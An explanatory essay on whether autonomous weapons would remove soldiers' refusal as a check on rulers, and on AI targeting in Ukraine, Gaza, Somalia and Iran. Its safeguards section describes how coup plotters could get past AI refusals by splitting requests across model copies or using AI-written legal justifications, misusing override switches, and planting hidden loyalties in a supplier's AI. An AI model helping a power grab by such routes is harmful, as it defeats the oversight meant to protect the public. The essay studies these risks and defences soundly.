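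In March 2025, Hungary's parliament, controlled by Viktor Orbán's party, passed a law that allowed police to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. They could be fined up to about €500. Critics argued that the law violated the AI Act, since attending a banned march isn't one of the serious crimes on the Act's list. But the Act's ban on live scanning would apply only if the police identified people during the march or soon afterwards. If they searched recordings later, they would fall under the weaker rules, which weren't yet in force.

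Organisers estimated that perhaps 200,000 people marched in Budapest in June despite the ban, and the police later said they wouldn't fine the participants. The size of the crowd may have protected people more than the AI Act did. Fining 200,000 people would have been a huge political risk for a government that faced an election the following spring. A march of 500 people wouldn't have had that protection, and software could have identified most of them just as easily.

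## Would machine soldiers remove a check on rulers?

Soldiers and police can protect a crowd by refusing to attack it. Amodei fears that a ruler with an autonomous army would no longer risk such a refusal. In March 2026 he warned that one leader could in theory command ten million drones, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026). His argument holds only if human refusal has in fact restrained rulers.

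### When security forces stop obeying

The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most of these campaigns tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The study also recorded whether the security forces had defected, counting only large-scale breakdowns in carrying out orders, not a few desertions.

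Among nonviolent campaigns, defections multiplied the odds of success by about 46. For example, a campaign with a 20% chance of success without defections (odds of 1 to 4) would have a 92% chance with them (odds of 46 to 4). Among violent campaigns, defections had no clear effect.

The figure of 46 is shaky because it rests on only 94 campaigns and the data don't show whether the defections came before or after the campaign began winning. Soldiers may abandon a government because it is already falling. Stephan and Chenoweth warn that they can't establish cause and effect. Across all the campaigns, peaceful or not, that governments met with violence, defections multiplied the odds of success by only 4.4. About 48% of the nonviolent campaigns that succeeded did so without defections.

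Other researchers have since disputed the statistics in the book that grew out of this work, Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, conclude that the book misreported some results and that the advantage of peaceful campaigns doesn't survive reasonable changes to the analysis. Chenoweth's website now has an erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables, both from April 2026. The dispute is mainly about whether peaceful campaigns do better than violent ones, not whether defections help, but it is another reason not to rely on the exact size of any of these effects.

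Soldiers can also disobey without changing sides. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that peaceful campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support. Desertion and joining the other side are more common when the campaign is violent.

### Manila in 1986 and Beijing in 1989

Soldiers who shirked their orders helped bring down Ferdinand Marcos, the president of the Philippines. In February 1986 he claimed to have won an election that many Filipinos believed he had stolen. His defence minister and a senior general rebelled and took shelter in two military camps in Manila, and hundreds of thousands of people filled the road outside to protect them. Marines in armoured vehicles turned back when they met civilians praying in their path. A marine colonel was then ordered to shell one of the camps. He told his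 superiors that he was still positioning his guns, and never fired. Helicopter crews with orders to attack the same camp landed there and joined the rebels. Marcos fled the country the next day.

An autonomous gun has no pity for the crowd, so it would have fired when ordered unless its makers had designed it to reject the order.

Three years later, the Chinese army obeyed when Communist Party leaders ordered it to clear Beijing of protesters. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops in, and the party removed and later imprisoned him. His troops went in anyway, alongside units from many other parts of the country, and on the night of June 3 they shot their way towards Tiananmen Square. The army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

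Xu's refusal failed because the party could replace him and had plenty of other units. In Manila, so many people refused within a few days that Marcos ran out of replacements. Even successful refusal doesn't necessarily lead to democracy. Koehler and Albrecht's *Revolutions and the Military* found that when military leaders seize power during a mass uprising, they usually aim to preserve the authoritarian system.

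### Soldiers watch each other

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why soldiers tend to refuse orders together or hardly at all. He sees a coup as a coordination game, in which everyone has a reason to do what they expect others to do. His evidence includes a database of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana. Most of the officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017). They tried to join the side they expected to win, partly to keep their own soldiers alive. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won.

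The pattern of successes fits this theory. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz counted 477 attempted military coups between 1950 and 2017 in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (2021), of which 229 succeeded. Attempts by officers who belonged to the political elite, such as chiefs of staff, succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 29% for other officers. A chief of staff can more easily persuade the army that the outcome is already decided. But the gap may have another explanation. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters act only when their chances justify the risk of execution, so success rates reflect how much risk they will accept. Junior officers may accept worse odds.

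The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is the best evidence for Amodei's argument. Hardliners detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into Moscow. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* says all the high-level officers supported them. But Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, and his allies spread word that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. According to Orbach, the plotters became almost certain that their troops wouldn't obey, and called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment. They backed down because they doubted their soldiers, and they would have had no such doubt about machines that they knew would obey.

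Orbach thinks Singh underrates the influence of ideology and civilians. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. This example weakens Singh's claims about broadcasting and street protests more than his central idea that soldiers watch each other.

If he is right about that, automation could remove the check long before it replaced every soldier. Suppose a president orders ten brigades stationed around the capital to arrest the members of parliament. Each commander wants to refuse, but will do so only if at least five brigades refuse together, because a smaller mutiny would end in prison or worse. With ten human brigades, any five are enough. If machines replace three, five of the remaining seven have to refuse. If machines replace six, the four remaining commanders know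 they can't reach five, so they all obey, even though 40% of the army is still human.

The same machines could protect an elected government from a coup by its own generals. A colonel who wanted to overthrow the president couldn't win over machine brigades that obeyed only lawful orders from above. But automation would also make it easier for whoever commands the army to abuse that power.

### Willing killers and very small coups

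Human soldiers are often a poor safeguard, because ordinary people have carried out terrible orders in large numbers. The historian Christopher Browning studied a German reserve police battalion of about 500 men, many of them middle-aged, who were ordered in July 1942 to shoot the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów. Their commander offered to excuse the older men if they didn't feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. Others dropped out during the day, but the battalion killed about 1,500 people. The political scientist Scott Straus estimates that around 200,000 people took part in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, many of them with machetes and clubs. The Iranian government also found enough people to shoot protesters this January.

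Such cases show that a government can often find people willing to kill for it, especially if it can persuade them that the victims are enemies. Stephan and Chenoweth note that a protest movement may have less influence over soldiers who differ from it in language, religion or culture. A human army probably protects a majority from its rulers better than it protects a despised minority.

But even the Nazis had to plan around human reluctance. The strain on the men who did the shooting was one reason SS leaders turned to gas vans and then gas chambers. The killing still needed many willing people, but fewer of them had to look at a victim and pull a trigger. Autonomous weapons would reduce that number further.

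Rulers and plotters have sometimes needed very few helpers. In 1969 about 70 young officers and soldiers, mostly from the signal corps, overthrew the king of Libya, and other army units quickly rallied to them. A small automated force might therefore be enough to carry out a coup. But the 70 men couldn't have held Libya against the rest of the army, so they needed everyone else to accept the coup. A small force of machines would need that acceptance too.

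### The people a drone army still needs

All military drones need people to keep them working. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people, including mechanics and video analysts, to keep a single Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Small attack drones need far fewer, but somebody still has to build them, charge their batteries, attach the explosives, drive them to the launch site and repair the ones that come back.

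Suppose a ruler wants to use 5,000 autonomous drones against a city, and a team of four can prepare 50 drones in a day. Preparing them all in one day would take 100 teams, or 400 people. That is a large conspiracy, but the ruler would need 5,000 pilots if each drone had its own.

These 400 people would also find it harder to refuse than a soldier facing a crowd, because they would do their work before the attack and might believe they were preparing for an exercise. When Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian airbases in 2025, the lorry drivers reportedly didn't know what they were carrying. If an army stored its drones charged and armed in launch containers, the last person able to refuse might have finished work weeks before the order to attack.

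A ruler would depend on people again if the violence continued. Batteries run down and drones crash, and the people preparing the next 5,000 would have seen what the first 5,000 did. For now, autonomous drones would help a ruler more with a sudden massacre or coup than with years of repression.

A ruler who wanted to need nobody at all would have to automate much more than the attack:

| Work | How far automation has got | Who can still refuse |
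|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets and attacking | Some weapons can do both | The people who activate the weapons |
| Arming, moving and repairing weapons | Mostly human work | Armourers, drivers and mechanics |
| Making drones, chips and explosives | Machines do part of it | Factory workers and foreign suppliers |
| Maintaining the AI | AI writes much of the code, but people still direct the work | Engineers |
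| Making arrests, guarding prisoners and running the country | Software does some of the office work | Police, guards, judges and officials |

Amodei's argument holds in full only if machines can do all the work listed in the table. As machines take over more of this work, a ruler comes to depend on smaller groups, such as mechanics and engineers, instead of soldiers. Each group he still needs can obstruct him, though a single mechanic is less likely than a soldier to know what his work is for.

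### A ban at home, an off switch and weapons that refuse

Amodei's June 2026 proposals would ban the military and the police from using fully autonomous weapons domestically. American law already restricts what the army may do at home, but the Insurrection Act lets a president send troops to put down a rebellion, and presidents have wide discretion to decide what counts as one. A ban without that exception would improve on current law.

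The weakness of a ban is that someone attempting a coup has already decided to break the law, and the weapons would still exist in bases inside the country. But a ban could help people coordinate. If it had no exceptions, every officer, judge and protester would know at the same moment that the government had broken the ban when the first armed autonomous drone appeared over an American city. If it allowed such drones against "terrorists", people would argue about whether the government had broken it.

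Amodei also suggests giving a court or a legal review panel an off switch for the weapons. But a weapon built to keep fighting when an enemy jams its radio can also miss the signal to stop. Designers could instead make the weapons shut down unless the court renews their permission every few days. An enemy could then disarm the country by cutting off or killing the judges.

The voting rule is just as hard to choose. If any one member of a five-person panel can stop the army, a foreign government could disarm the country by bribing or threatening one member. If all five must agree to stop it, a president needs only one ally on the panel to keep the weapons running. A majority of three is a reasonable compromise, but a president who appoints the members can gain control of the panel over time. The panel would also have to act within hours, whereas courts normally take months.

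Amodei's other idea is to train the weapons, and especially the systems that coordinate them, to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly following orders. The emphasis on coordination makes sense because the small chip in a cheap drone may recognise a tank but can't judge whether an order is constitutional, so any refusal would have to come from the larger system that sends the drone out.

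Machines that can refuse orders could be a much better or much worse check on rulers than people are. Suppose each of 200 pilots has a one-in-ten chance of refusing to bomb a city. If they decide independently, about 20 will refuse, and the chance that nobody does is less than one in a billion. If copies of one AI model fly the 200 aircraft instead, with the same one-in-ten chance of refusing, they will probably all decide alike, so the whole force will obey nine times out of ten and otherwise stay on the ground. If training could raise the chance of refusal to 99%, the machines would be a far better safeguard than the pilots.

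Reaching 99% would be hard. Forethought argues that military leaders could use AI to write legal justifications that persuade other AI systems to support a coup. A plotter could also divide the work among copies of a model, asking one for the duty rosters of the presidential guard, another to draft an emergency decree, and a third for a plan to keep the television stations on air. Each request could have an innocent purpose. Forethought therefore recommends reviewing logs of how people use the models over many sessions, as well as training the models to refuse. Armies will also want a way to overrule a weapon that wrongly refuses a lawful order in battle, and a plotter could use the same override.

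### Dividing the suppliers and the command

Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent companies to develop their weapons. A hidden loyalty or software flaw in one company's AI would then affect only part of the force. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's autonomous weapons and one had secretly made its weapons loyal to its chief executive, the other two thirds could still oppose a coup.

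This does little against a head of state, because all three companies have the same customer. A president who wants weapons that prioritize his orders can require them in all three contracts. The companies might also build on the same underlying model or buy the same components, and so share flaws without knowing it. A third of an army could also be enough for a surprise attack.

The proposal that most directly addresses the risk of military AI being loyal to one person is that no individual should be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought suggests that orders should pass through several officials or need the approval of several senior officers, possibly with a judge able to veto them. In effect, the software would require a coup leader to have other people's cooperation, as human armies always have without being designed to.

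However, nobody can say how much force is enough for a coup, since that depends on how everyone else reacts. Requiring several approvals also slows an army down, which matters if missiles are on their way. And a president can often replace officials who say no. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, the deputy refused too, and the third in line carried out the order. But the refusals made the dismissal a public scandal, which helped end Nixon's presidency. An approval rule would work better if officials had fixed terms and the software notified the legislature whenever an official withheld approval.

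A determined ruler could get around any one of these safeguards. Forethought replies that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who will try only if they get an easy chance. They may not go to the trouble of capturing a review panel, rewriting three contracts and dismissing several generals, and anyone who did would give the public some warning. This is a good reason to set up several safeguards together, and to do so before an army has many autonomous weapons, while no leader has much to lose by agreeing.

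### What AI companies' rules say about seizing power

Forethought reported in April 2025 that the rules governing AI models weren't designed to address the risk of coups. At least one company's rules now address it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should think and behave. It absolutely forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control. People seizing such control used to need the help of soldiers, officials and employees, who might have refused. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse as they might have, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether somebody is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

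OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for its models, ruled out their use for persecution or mass surveillance and said humanity should stay in control of AI. OpenAI's *Principles for national security partnerships*, which apply to government customers, favour uses that "strengthen democratic governance and avoid concentration of power", and exclude mass domestic surveillance.

OpenAI is warier of giving its models something like a conscience. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company doesn't train them to choose which instructions to obey according to their own view of what is good for society. The worry behind this is sound, because an AI that overruled people whenever it thought it knew better would hold power that nobody had voted for. But the colonel in Manila had no fixed list of forbidden uses to go by, and such a list may miss a coup that its writers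 didn't foresee.

These documents state what the companies intend, and a model may not always comply. A company can also change its rules or train a separate model for a particular customer. Anthropic's constitution covers the Claude models that the company offers generally, but not some that it trains for specialised uses. It does not apply to the software in another company's drone, or to an open model that a defence ministry has retrained.

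## Have AI targeting and drone autonomy increased killing in war?

No government seems to have sent an autonomous army against its own people yet, but armies have used drones and AI targeting systems against enemies in several wars. The results are easy to misread because people use "AI warfare" to mean three things: cheap piloted drones, which need no AI; drones with some autonomy in flight or attack; and AI targeting systems, which identify targets for ordinary bombs and missiles.

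A rise in deaths from piloted drones is weak evidence about the effects of AI targeting or drone autonomy. It also matters whether the dead are soldiers or civilians, because the laws of war allow armies to kill enemy soldiers. A weapon that kills more soldiers may therefore be working as intended, unlike one that kills more civilians.

### How total deaths can rise as strikes become more accurate

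The number of civilians who die in a bombing campaign is the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of civilians each strike kills. AI could raise the first number and lower the second. In these invented examples, an army starts using an AI targeting system:

| | Strikes per day | Civilian deaths per strike | Civilian deaths per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| With AI, same rules | 100 | 1 | 100 |
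| With AI, looser rules | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| With AI, stricter rules | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |

With the same rules, each strike kills two thirds fewer civilians, but the army strikes five times as often, so daily deaths rise by two thirds. The army could truthfully say that its strikes were more precise than ever, even as total deaths rose. A change in how many bystanders commanders are willing to kill can outweigh both effects. In the last three rows, deaths range from 50 to 400 a day with the same software.

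The calculation assumes that the army never runs out of targets. If it wanted to destroy only 2,000 bridges and depots, it would need 100 days and kill 6,000 civilians without AI. With AI and the same rules, it would need 20 days and kill 2,000 civilians. The effect on civilian deaths therefore depends largely on whether AI helps an army strike the same targets faster or gives it more targets. Software that looks for individual fighters can add many more, because a country has far more fighters than bridges.

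### Piloted drones in Ukraine

Drones now do most of the killing at the front in Ukraine. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov's statement that drones carry out more than 95% of battlefield strikes. A drone that hits an empty trench also counts as a strike, so this isn't the same as 95% of casualties. In early 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed.

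Ukraine's defence ministry says Ukrainian drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026, or about 30,000 a month (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). Ukraine has an interest in reporting a high figure, but it does check some of its claims. Its Unmanned Systems Forces count only losses verified in Delta, the military's digital battlefield system (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*). Their commander says the real toll is higher.

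Nobody outside the two armies knows how many of the 302,000 died. In many past wars, about one in four casualties died. *Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, cites commanders who say up to 70% of Russian casualties are now deaths. One likely reason is that drones make it very dangerous to evacuate the wounded. The ministry's figure would mean about 75,000 deaths at the older ratio and more than 210,000 at 70%.

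Either number would be mass killing, counting deaths over time, though nearly all the victims were soldiers at war. The killing has mostly not required autonomy, because both armies found enough drone pilots.

Civilians are dying too. The UN monitors in Ukraine publish a separate count for short-range drones, which are mostly piloted. It includes only the cases they could verify, so the true numbers are probably higher:

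| Period | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Civilians injured | Killed or injured per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 | 146 |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 | 322 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | 448 |

The annual figures come from *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, and the October figures come from the mission's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). Short-range drones killed or injured 562 civilians in September, more than in October, according to EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026). A local ceasefire near the city of Kherson may have helped lower the October figure.

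The war is becoming deadlier for civilians mainly because of weapons other than short-range drones. Short-range drones' share of civilian casualties fell from 26% in 2025 to 19% in October 2026 because casualties from other weapons grew faster. Long-range missiles and drones caused 55% of civilian casualties in October. Glide bombs, which planes release from a distance, caused 18% but killed more people than short-range drones. On November 17 the monitors said the war had killed more civilians in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

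Many long-range drones fly autonomously for hundreds of kilometres, but usually to a target whose coordinates a person entered before launch. When one hits an apartment building in Kyiv, the cause may be an order to hit the city, a navigation error or Ukrainian jamming, none of which involves the drone selecting civilians as its target.

The precision of piloted drones also does little to protect civilians when the attacker wants to kill them. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by using short-range drones against civilians in and around Kherson. The pilots could see people walking, cycling and waiting for buses, and attacked them anyway. Arkin's case for more humane machines doesn't apply to an army that deliberately targets civilians.

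### What autonomy adds to a drone

Terminal guidance probably makes drones much more effective. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that it raised the share of attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs an average of about 1.3 drones per hit, down from almost seven.

These figures don't come from a controlled test. Units may save guided drones for the best targets or give them to their best pilots, and the companies that make the software want to sell it. Other published hit rates for Ukrainian drones conflict. But a large improvement is plausible, because jamming is strongest near the target and a pilot often loses the video feed in the last few seconds.

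Few drones had this software when Bondar wrote. Ukraine ordered about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, less than 1% of that year's total of well over a million. The share is probably higher now, but neither army publishes it. Even a small share could increase the number of hits. If 5% of drones had guidance that hit 75% of the time and the other 95% hit 15% of the time, the guided drones would account for about a fifth of all hits, and total hits would be 20% higher than without guidance.

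A higher hit rate means more dead soldiers unless the army launches fewer drones, which an army short of drones has no reason to do. Guidance could raise or lower civilian deaths. It would help prevent crashes when a drone loses its link and drifts, including those that may hit a house. But if the pilot has mistaken a family's car for a military one, guidance makes the family more likely to die.

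Weapons that choose their own targets seem to have killed far fewer people. The V2U drone is the best-known Russian weapon that may be able to do this, and the attack that killed three people at a petrol station in July 2026 is one of the few reported cases in which a drone's AI apparently picked the target. Russian attacks of all kinds killed roughly a hundred times as many civilians in October alone as that attack did. However, some autonomous attacks may have gone unnoticed, because a drone's wreckage can show that it carried an AI chip without showing whether the chip or a person chose the target.

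Camouflage is one reason for the limited use of autonomous targeting. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told Air Force Times that it works for "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". It is well suited to finding a column of tanks on an open road but not two soldiers under a thermal blanket in a ruined village, where a person watching the video may notice a footprint or a cable that the software misses.

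### The Kargu drones in Libya

The first reported attack on people by an autonomous weapon came before the war in Ukraine, and experts still dispute it. In March 2021, a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had hunted down forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from Tripoli a year earlier. The panel said such weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

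A UN panel reported that fighters in Libya had been hunted down by remotely piloted aircraft or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu drone. It described what the Kargu was programmed to do, but didn't say which mode its operators had used or that a Kargu had killed anyone. Newspapers nevertheless reported that a robot might have killed people autonomously for the first time. The manufacturer's chief executive later said the drone couldn't select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, though the company had advertised its autonomous abilities.

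Wreckage proves that somebody brought Kargu drones to Libya, and the case is reasonable evidence that a weapon able to choose human targets had reached a war by 2020. It is poor evidence that the drones chose human targets themselves, because settling that would take their internal records or testimony from the people who launched them, and neither is public.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known reporting on AI targeting systems concerns the Israeli campaign in Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The two main systems it described were Gospel, which recommended buildings to attack, and Lavender, which scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were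 to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known fighters and searched for other people who shared them. Changing phones often or belonging to a messaging group with a known fighter could raise someone's score. The army then chose a threshold score, and a lower threshold put more people on the list. At its peak, the list contained about 37,000 people.

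The officers said that the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and approved it for wide use about two weeks into the war. If the error rate of about 10% held for all 37,000 names on the list, about 3,700 of those people had no real connection to the groups. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, 26 officers could review the whole list in one eight-hour shift.

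The officers also said in the investigation that, in the first weeks, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. Another program alerted the army when a listed man had gone home, and the army often bombed him there at night, with his family in the house. It used unguided bombs on many junior fighters to save the more expensive guided ones.

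The limits were maximums, and the list was not a record of strikes. If the army had attacked all 37,000 people on the list and killed 15 civilians each time, more than half a million would have died, about a quarter of Gaza's population. That didn't happen. But the reported rules allowed many civilian deaths even when the software had correctly identified a fighter.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it didn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It acknowledged that the Lavender database existed, but said that officers used it to compare intelligence sources, not as a list of people they were allowed to attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders weighed the expected harm to civilians in every case.

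Later reporting has supported the claims about the rules more than those about the software. In December 2024 the New York Times, drawing on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order on October 7, 2023 had let mid-ranking Israeli officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths per strike. In earlier wars the limit had often been zero and had rarely reached ten. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its strikes were lawful.

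In August 2025 the Guardian, *+972* and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database of named fighters. By May 2025 it listed about 8,900 as dead or probably dead, while Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. If the database were complete, about 83% of the dead would have been civilians. It probably omitted some unidentified fighters, so the true share may be lower. The Israeli military disputed the figures. The database can't show which people died because the AI targeting system Lavender had flagged them, and no court or inquiry appears to have published records that would.

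By a rough comparison, Israel hit about four times as many targets per day in Gaza early in the war that began in 2023 as it did in the 2014 war, and deaths per target rose from about 0.4 to about 0.7. According to figures the Guardian reported, Israel struck between 5,000 and 6,000 targets in 51 days of fighting in 2014, and the UN counted about 2,250 Palestinian deaths. Israel said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the later war, and Gaza's health ministry counted about 11,000 deaths.

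These figures mix fighters with civilians and include people who died in ground fighting, so they don't measure precision. But they show no sign that the army struck more often while killing fewer people each time. Strikes and deaths per strike both rose, as in the invented example with looser rules. Gospel probably helped supply the targets. A former Israeli chief of staff had said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. He was describing how many targets the army could find, but people decided to bomb so many of them, and to do it while families were at home.

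### Before and after Maven in Somalia

Somalia is one of the few places where somebody was already counting the dead when an army introduced an AI targeting system. Airwars, a British organisation that tracks civilian harm, has records of alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, and Project Maven's image recognition arrived at an American base there in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation also published in The Intercept.

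Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) cites Airwars, which recorded 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the next two years. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

About two thirds of the increase in civilian deaths came from more strikes, and one third from more deaths per strike. Before Maven, each strike killed 0.39 civilians on average. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which is 35 more than before. The other 19 extra deaths came from a rise to 0.52 deaths per strike.

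*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but the figures are also weak evidence that Maven increased harm. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which lifted a rule requiring near certainty that a strike wouldn't hurt civilians. That change could by itself explain both parts of the increase. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is secret and may have been small.

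Later US strikes in Somalia suggest that policy has a larger effect on the number of strikes than AI targeting does. The United States carried out 48 strikes there during Joe Biden's four years as president, or one a month, and at least 207 in the first year and a half of Trump's second term, or almost 12 a month, according to FDD's Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026). The Pentagon had Maven throughout both periods, and kept improving it under Biden while strikes were rare.

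One strike in Syria shows how Maven could contribute to deaths even when its detections are accurate. In October 2019, American special forces raided the hideout of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. According to Shabibi, the software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said all three were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

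The software correctly detected a vehicle but couldn't identify who was inside or why they were driving, and the commander had to guess during a raid. Without Maven, Barakat's friends might have driven past unseen. Better detection can therefore lead to more civilian deaths if an army doesn't get correspondingly better at understanding what it finds.

### The war against Iran in 2026

The United States used an AI targeting system on a much larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, software that the American company Palantir built. After a month the figure was 13,000. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a Reuters report that Maven supported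 almost all of the American strikes.

"Supported" can mean anything from an analyst asking the system to find every missile launcher in a province to an analyst looking up coordinates that someone had entered years earlier. American planners have studied Iran for decades and had probably chosen many of the first day's targets long before. The speed of the opening attack therefore does not prove that software found 1,000 new targets in a day. But the military did say, in a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or even days.

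On the first morning, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156 to at least 175. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime.

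The immediate cause seems to have been old information. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites reports that an American military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible and that the strike relied on outdated targeting data. The role of AI is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably a common kind of human error rather than new technology. They also said Anthropic's Claude, which worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, didn't directly create targets. By November, media reports cited by O'Connor blamed ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI as well as old intelligence.

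These accounts are compatible, because a person can make a human error by approving an old record that a computer presents. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon's investigation would have to determine whether the software made the error more likely. The Associated Press (2026) reported that officials had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school, but the Pentagon hadn't published its findings after 120 days. It still hadn't when O'Connor wrote, almost nine months after the attack.

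The Pentagon had also weakened its protections for civilians. Under Biden, it had set up teams to check that targets were military and to help list places not to strike, including schools. Michigan Public reported in the second week of the war that Hegseth had cut these teams by 90%. Air Force Times reported that the team assessing civilian casualties at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had gone from ten people to one. ProPublica interviewed Bryant, a targeting specialist and former adviser to the programme, who couldn't help thinking about what might have gone differently.

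A full team might have compared the old record with a recent satellite picture and noticed a playground, or it might still have missed the school among 1,000 other targets. The software and the cuts were both in place that day, so it's impossible to tell from this strike how much each was to blame. It's also impossible to tell from one disaster whether the average strike in Iran killed more or fewer civilians than it would have without AI.

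By July, the American commander had reported that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to sources cited by Axios. In the example with 2,000 bridges and depots, running out of targets would have ended the killing early, but in Iran the fighting continued into November. Feldstein, the Carnegie researcher, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. If leaders respond to running out of targets by looking for less important ones, faster targeting will add to the deaths instead of shortening the war.

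### Why people approve what the software suggests

Officials defended AI targeting in Gaza and Iran by saying that a person made the final decision. Human review protects civilians only if the reviewer would sometimes reject a target. Reviewers may fail to do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it enough, even when there are signs that it is wrong.

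Automated weapons have killed people by mistake before, even with humans in charge. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile system mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile. Its operators had very little time, trusted the display and fired, killing both airmen on board. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot down an American navy jet and killed its pilot.

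An experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, published in 2024, suggests that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in pictures, sometimes with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust its advice, while those who knew a lot were more balanced. The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so the results may not apply to trained officers. But an army that quickly gives AI to thousands of staff will have many who know only a little about it, and they may rely on it too much.

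Automation bias can make more accurate software more dangerous, because people check its output less carefully once they trust it. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. Its users know it is unreliable, so they check carefully and reject 40 of the 50, leaving ten wrongful strikes. A new version gets only 20 of 1,000 wrong, but its users have come to trust it and reject just two of those, so wrongful strikes rise to 18.

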